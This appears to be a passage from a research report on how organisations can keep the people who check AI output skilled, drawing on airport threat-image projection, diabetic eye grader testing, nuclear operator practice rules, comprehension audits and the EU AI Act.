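All three groups should do worse if the code gets harder for everyone during the year, but group A should fall behind first, then group B, if the checker is causing the decline. This design would have helped in the Polish colonoscopy study, where all four clinics adopted AI at about the same time.

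Randomising the order would not by itself show whether people had lost skill or were making less effort, a question the Polish study also left unresolved. Gan and Gan suggest also giving extra training to some teams, chosen at random, to see whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline. They warn that equal hours of training do not guarantee equal learning, so the study would have to measure what people learned.

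The comparison also ends at 18 months, when no group remains without the checker, so the design is weak at detecting losses that take five or ten years. Giving the last group the checker later would help, but an organisation with a good checker may not want to withhold it.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports already use seeded errors in everyday work. Software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into scans of passengers' bags and records whether the security officers inspecting the scans, called screeners, notice them. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener sees a message after finding or missing a planted image, and after raising an alarm when no image was planted. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many planted images must retrain and pass a test before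 returning to work.

The planted images are not always convincing. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of them. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, sometimes because a gun lay in plain view where no attacker would leave it. They judged 65% unrealistic when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% when it was inside a bag.

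Screeners at that airport found 88% of planted threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate how many real threats they would find. The scores can still help to compare screeners, since those who find more planted threats also do better on a certification test. Judged on hit rate alone, though, a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. A company that plants bugs in AI-written code would also need to make them realistic, because reviewers may learn to spot planted bugs that look unlike the AI's own mistakes.

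Planting targets can also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, ran four experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar ones. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and adding displays with known targets reduced this effect. In the last experiment, detection of the letter that appeared most often in the added displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of a letter that appeared in them less often rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection of a letter that never appeared in the added displays did not improve.

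The benefit appeared even when nobody told the students whether they had found the planted target, and Becker and colleagues think it came mainly from making that target seem more common. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. An organisation that plants the same few kinds of bug may therefore improve detection of those bugs but overestimate how good its reviewers are. The sessions were also short and used simple letters, so they are weak evidence about skill over years.

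Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system. But the US government classifies its performance data, so outside researchers cannot easily check how well the system works at US airports.

Government records were incomplete too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported required data on screeners' ability to identify prohibited items. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, did not systematically analyse the results for national trends. GAO reported that the TSA issued new procedures for collecting the planted-image data in October 2016. It also reported that government inspectors found deficiencies in screeners' performance in 2017 through covert tests, in which people carry hidden items through checkpoints.

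### Monthly tests for eye graders

Graders in England's diabetic eye screening programme check photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The programme also tests them separately from this daily work. Public Health England's official guidance, *Diabetic eye screening*, requires each regular grader to complete at least ten monthly test sets a year, each with 20 images. Managers see each grader's sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes detected) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes correctly cleared).

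PHE Screening's *How we’re getting it right for testing and training diabetic eye image graders* (2017) describes a system that gave graders a green flag for sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 80%, and a red flag for sensitivity of 80% or below. Of the nearly 1,600 graders on the system, only four had a red flag. Nearly 500 had taken no test in the previous three months, which PHE Screening attributed to duplicate entries and people who should no longer have been registered. Graders with a red flag can take extra recovery test sets, and NHS England's *Diabetic eye screening* provides guidance on these.

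Luck can affect a grader's score even on a test of 200 images a year. If 50 of them showed disease, a grader who truly detects 85% of cases would score 80% or less about one year in five. The small number of red flags suggests that most graders are much better than 85%, or that the test is easier than real screening. Public Health England cautions that the results do not measure graders' "live" standard, and treats them as only one part of quality checking. Graders may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

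In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) describe the scheme as one of the few that regularly benchmark clinicians' diagnostic performance, and argue that nobody can assess deskilling without measurements. If English graders began using AI, their managers would already have earlier scores for comparison, which Dana's employer lacks.

Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals establish a baseline by having clinicians handle some cases without AI, and that they introduce unannounced breaks from it. A surprise break tests readiness more realistically, but a clinician who struggles in the first hour may only need time to catch up on their patients.

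### Asking people to explain their work

Seeded errors test whether people can find faults, while comprehension audits test whether they understand what they and their AI agents have built. Bodkin and colleagues propose these audits for companies developing the most capable AI. Auditors choose a piece of research or software and study it without telling the team. They then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to cram. In the meeting, the team may use AI only to find and display material.

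For every important aspect of a project, at least one team member must be able to explain what the team did and why. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know. If the team can't explain its work, it must pause the project, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it until the team can demonstrate understanding. After repeated failures, the company suspends the team's permission to release anything and withdraws affected releases. The company should not discipline individuals, because that would give them a reason to hide what they don't know.

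Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional team of five whose software compares experimental models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, the software passed its tests, and people reviewed every change. The team leader describes the design well and says that the software excludes any run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where the code does this. A colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be chosen as the best. The team fails the audit because nobody knows whether that has happened.

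If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Auditors could improve these odds by starting with projects that show warning signs, such as a falling rate of review comments.

An audit would miss several kinds of lost skill. Auditors ask people about work they directed, but a safety evaluator often has to find errors in a system somebody else built. One knowledgeable member can get a whole team through the audit, which hides the decline of the others. A team can also pass despite a mistake. In another of Bodkin and colleagues' fictional cases, an engineer reruns a test that gave an odd result and reports only the second run, but can't justify leaving out the first. The team passes because it understands what it did, although the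 auditors recommend more rigorous analysis.

The auditors would need much of the same skill as the people they question. Bodkin and colleagues want them to have the technical knowledge of subject experts. In the first fictional case, asking to see the code exposed the false answer, and an auditor could ask for it without knowing the answer. But someone had to suspect that unfinished runs might be a problem. An auditor who had read only an AI's summary might have accepted what the team leader said.

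No AI company has yet tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot in which two full-time outside auditors would hold about two meetings a week. The pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' initial training and access. The two auditors would grade each team separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement would not prove them right, since two auditors who prepared with the same AI could overlook the same gap. If they found few problems, either the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the gaps, and the pilot could not show which. Testing the auditors on staged interviews with known gaps would help to answer that.

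## What keeps unassisted skill alive, and what does it cost?

Regular practice without AI, followed by feedback on what the person missed, is the most plausible way to keep unassisted skill, but all forms of it take working time. The nuclear power industry has detailed rules for keeping people in practice. For people who check AI, there are many proposals but almost no trials. The best-known experiment measured how well people decide while an AI advises them, not what they can do later without it.

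### The rules for reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run American reactors and sets a practice floor, a minimum amount of work they must do within a set period. According to the eCFR, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under a licensed colleague's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before they return.

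Operators also retrain in cycles of no more than two years. They take a written exam and an annual operating test, in which they must carry out a broad sample of the required actions. The standard programme adds a list of exercises, which operators can do on a simulator that closely matches their own plant. They practise some every year, such as shutting the reactor down and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as responding to a failed nuclear instrument or a malfunction in an automatic control system. The NRC may approve a differently designed programme, but it must still include the exam and the annual test.

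The shift minimum guarantees only recent experience. Seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, about 11% of a full-time quarter, and an operator could spend all of them watching automatic systems that work perfectly. The exercises and the annual test make operators use the skills they need in an emergency. An AI company that copied only the shift minimum would count hours of AI-assisted evaluation, which might not exercise unassisted skill at all.

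The regulation does not explain why seven shifts are enough. Operators of reactors that do not generate power, such as those used for research, need only four hours a quarter, presumably because less can go wrong. That is 16 hours a year, compared with at least 224 for operators of power reactors. European airline pilots must spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, which also averages 16 a year, according to Ong and colleagues. These minimums vary so widely that they offer little guidance on how much practice an AI evaluator would need. As noted in the discussion of hand-flying, American aviation regulators advise airlines against setting such quotas without scientific evidence.

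The reactor rules may also change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026), a set of slides from February, lists the operator rules among those under revision. In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation that would make licensing control-room staff more flexible, according to a trade-press report, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

### What the equivalent would be for an AI evaluator

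The table is a hypothetical sketch of similar rules that an AI company might use for the evaluators who look for dangerous behaviour in its models.

| Rule for reactor operators | Possible rule for AI evaluators |
|---|---|
| 56 hours in the role every quarter | 56 hours a quarter of evaluation without AI, partly on transcripts chosen at random |
| Annual operating test | Annual test on unseen transcripts and experiments, some with seeded errors |
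| List of faults to practise | List of failures to practise, such as an AI judge that overlooks one kind of bad behaviour |
| Simulator that matches the plant | Recorded sessions from recent models, with known answers |
| 40 supervised hours after a lapse | A week of evaluating alongside a colleague who is in practice |
| Licence for one plant only | Separate approval for each kind of system, such as coding agents |

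The last row would be the hardest to apply. A reactor stays much the same for years, so an operator can learn its faults and rehearse them. AI companies release new models several times a year, and the models' errors may change from one year to the next. The company would have to revise its list of failures and its recorded sessions with each major model, or its evaluators would be learning the mistakes of old models.

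Practice would also cost an AI company more than it costs a power plant. A plant has to staff its control room anyway, so the shift minimum mostly affects who works there. Evaluators get less done when they switch off their AI tools.

### Refreshers and simulated cases

People may be able to keep a skill without doing the job in which they learned it. Gan and Gan suggest that simulations, independent diagnosis or specially designed exercises could replace routine work. They cite a 2011 analysis in which McGaghie and colleagues pooled 14 studies of medical training. Simulation combined with deliberate practice (repeated attempts at tasks near the limit of one's ability, with feedback on each) taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. The analysis concerns how people learn skills, so it is only indirect evidence about how to keep them.

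Simulated cases are useful practice for people who check AI because they provide the feedback that ordinary reviewing lacks. Dana, the imaginary code reviewer, rarely hears about the bugs she misses at work. In an exercise with 20 planted errors, she could see every one she missed within the hour, while she still remembered what she was thinking.

The exercises have to cover enough kinds of error, because rehearsing a few familiar failures did not seem to help Casner's airline pilots. Gan and Gan say each task needs its own check that the exercises reproduce the range of cases in routine work. They also warn that counting course hours does not show that anyone has learned anything.

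Ong and colleagues want clinicians to practise situations in which the AI fails, and to discuss afterwards when they trusted it and why. Eye surgeons already rehearse a rare complication, the loss of gel from inside the eye, although hospitals organise these drills haphazardly. A drill for Dana might use a change that her checker has wrongly approved. Unlike unassisted reviewing, this would require her to resist the checker's verdict as well as find the bug. Such drills may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training did not prevent automation bias.

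In experiments on forgetting, people lost procedures within a few months and usually relearned them quickly, so an hour or two of practice every few weeks would probably keep a reviewer better prepared than one long course a year. Nobody has tested this on people who check AI.

### Scheduled work without AI

An organisation can also have people do some of their real work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unassisted exercises in the underlying task, and rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of it. Ong and colleagues propose quotas of cases that clinicians handle alone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest that software that divides tasks between people and AI should give people some tasks that AI could do, to maintain their skill. It could send junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability. None of the three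 papers trialled its proposals.

The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing the idea, though nobody designed them to do so. In Poland, doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, but their unassisted detection rate fell. If they had lost skill, that much unassisted work did not preserve it, and a minimum of 11% would be far too low. If they were making less effort, more days without AI would not help unless something also made them look harder.

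At the Japanese centre, AI ran in half of the examination rooms for three years and unassisted detection did not decline, which fits the idea that rotation preserves skill. But the study had no group of doctors who used AI for every patient, so it could not test whether constant use would have reduced unassisted detection. On days without AI, doctors also got no automatic feedback on which growths they had missed.

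Organisations have reason to fix the schedule in advance instead of leaving it to each person. Yao cites research by Fügener and colleagues in which people misjudged what they knew and so delegated knowledge work to AI poorly.

For newcomers, the timing of AI use matters as well as the amount. Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals might restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence. An experienced surgeon can test an AI's advice against years of cases, as Vaishya and Vaish point out, but a trainee may judge everything else by that advice. The restriction would make trainees slower than their peers elsewhere. It could also withhold real help, since the law students in Schwarcz's trial did better on unassisted work after they had used AI.

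### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Overseers can get some unassisted practice without giving up the AI if they reach their own verdict first. People are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its answer before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers record their view before they see the AI's. Vaishya and Vaish propose a similar exercise for trainee surgeons, who would reason through a case alone, then see the AI's recommendation and explain what it added and where it might be wrong. They would reward a well-argued disagreement over agreement that the trainee cannot explain.

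For Dana, this would mean writing down whether a change contains a bug, and where, before opening the checker's report. A minute later she would learn of any bugs she missed that the checker found, but not of those the checker also missed. Her first verdicts would also give a record of how well she reviews alone, although she might look less carefully if she knows that the checker is about to run.

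In the best-known experiment on such designs, from 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested 199 people making decisions with AI advice. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing them the AI's explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and the designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

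Buçinca and colleagues measured the decisions people made with the AI during the experiment, but did not test whether anyone could do the task better alone a month later, so the result concerns automation bias, not deskilling. A design could improve today's decisions without preserving skill, or the reverse. For instance, Mitchell and colleagues suggest interrupting an overseer at an important moment to ask "what evidence would change your mind?" That might stop a careless approval, but it gives little practice at finding errors from scratch because the overseer can already see the agent's proposal.

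Judging first can also make decisions worse. In the study of ear diagnoses, doctors were almost always right when they dropped their first diagnosis for the AI's, and wrong more than half the time when they overruled the AI. If committing to an answer makes people more reluctant to drop it, judging first will reduce accuracy wherever the AI is usually more accurate than they are.

### Tools that coach instead of answering

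A tool can also leave part of the work to its user. The clearest evidence that this helps is Bastani's experiment, in which a tool that gave hints avoided the harm done by one that gave answers, at least over four sessions of school mathematics.

A coaching checker for Dana might first flag that a change contains a problem, then name the function, and only then point to the line. She would do as much of the search as she could and still catch the bug. But if the tool flagged only changes where it had found a problem, she would never practise the harder part of her job, deciding whether a change is sound. The tool would also need to give her some sound code to review, without marking it as sound.

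Such a tool should take less time than working alone but more than reading a finished report. An employer that bought the checker to speed up reviews may not accept the extra time, and Dana can defeat the design by clicking through the hints until the line appears. The students in Bastani's study were also learning something new, and no published trial seems to have tested whether hints preserve a skill that people who check AI already have.

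### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be competent, but Gan and Gan point out that it does not specify how they keep that competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they could manage while part of the system is down. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

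The reactor rules settle both questions. Plants must also keep records of each operator's test answers, and the NRC may set the exam itself.

Article 26 arguably implies a duty to maintain skill, because an overseer who has lost it no longer has the necessary competence. But without a required test, neither the employer nor a regulator is likely to notice a breach. Mitchell and colleagues make a related criticism of governance frameworks in general, which list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

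The two articles also cover only high-risk systems. They apply to a hospital whose radiologists oversee a diagnostic tool, but would not normally apply to an evaluator who tests a new general-purpose model before its release.

### Slower work and missed errors

The amount of work lost to practice depends heavily on how people practise. Suppose Dana reviews 60 changes a day with her checker and 20 without it, and works 65 days a quarter, so she normally reviews 3,900 changes a quarter. One change in 20 contains a bug. She catches 90% of the bugs with the checker and 75% without it. Her employer adopts the reactor operators' minimum and has her practise without the checker seven days a quarter.

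| How Dana practises | Fewer changes reviewed per quarter | Extra bugs missed | What she learns about her misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real changes, checker off | 280 (7%) | About 1 | Almost nothing |
| Real changes, checker run after she decides | 280, plus time to read its reports | About none | Bugs that the checker catches |
| Old changes with seeded errors | 420 (11%) | None | Every seeded error |

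Running the checker afterwards looks like the best use of time, because it removes most of the risk and adds feedback while taking little longer. Dana couldn't work that way all the time, since she would review only 20 changes a day instead of 60. If she judged one change in 25 before running the checker, she would review about 7% fewer changes, the same reduction as with the seven days. The third method takes the most time, and someone also has to prepare the cases, but it is the only one that shows her errors that both she and the checker would miss.

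Missed errors matter more when the cases are patients. Based on the Swedish breast screening trial, a clinic whose radiologists read 1,000 women's scans without AI for practice could expect to find one or two fewer cancers than with AI. It could avoid this by having the AI read the same scans before results go out, or by using old scans with known outcomes. Either way, the clinic gives up some of the reading time that AI saved.

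In Gan and Gan's simulation, the price of guaranteeing a minimum level of detection ranged from nothing to about 15% of an organisation's costs, depending on the checker. But the simulation's rates of forgetting and learning are assumptions, so an employer can't use it to judge whether seven days a quarter is wasteful or far too little.

### Why staff may resist

Participants in Buçinca's experiment disliked the designs that protected them most, and employees may feel the same about unassisted practice. It is harder than assisted work and exposes mistakes that the checker would have hidden. It can also seem pointless when the checker has worked well for years. One accountant at AccComp often tuned out during the firm's internal training.

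Employers could watch for people who have stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether overseers spend less time on each review while approving just as much, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals look suspicious can also game the tracking by leaving the window open while doing something else.

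Rewards may work better than monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding careful scrutiny and dropping volume targets, which penalise anyone who takes time to practise. They also recommend that people not approve an AI's work if they benefit from the approval.

### Choosing which people and tasks to cover

An organisation loses less output if it keeps only some people in practice. Suppose Dana's company has 30 reviewers who handle 1,800 changes a day with the checker, and a tenth of those changes cannot wait if the checker fails. Each reviewer can handle 20 changes a day unaided, so the company needs nine of them to cover the 180 urgent changes. Keeping nine people in practice reduces the company's reviewing output by about 2%, compared with 7% for all 30.

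The kind of practice people need depends on what they would have to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over from an AI that has failed and detecting errors in its output. Someone who takes over needs practice at doing the work and getting up to date quickly, while someone who detects errors needs practice at finding faults in work that looks finished.

The total number of trained people can also hide a shortage in one role. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, an AI research conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32%, so each handled about 14 papers instead of 12. An AI company could likewise train dozens of people to spot bugs but have only two who can judge whether a safety experiment tested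 the right thing.

Nine is also too few if anyone is ill or leaves. AccComp's only accountant with outside training left just when the others needed to relearn the work.
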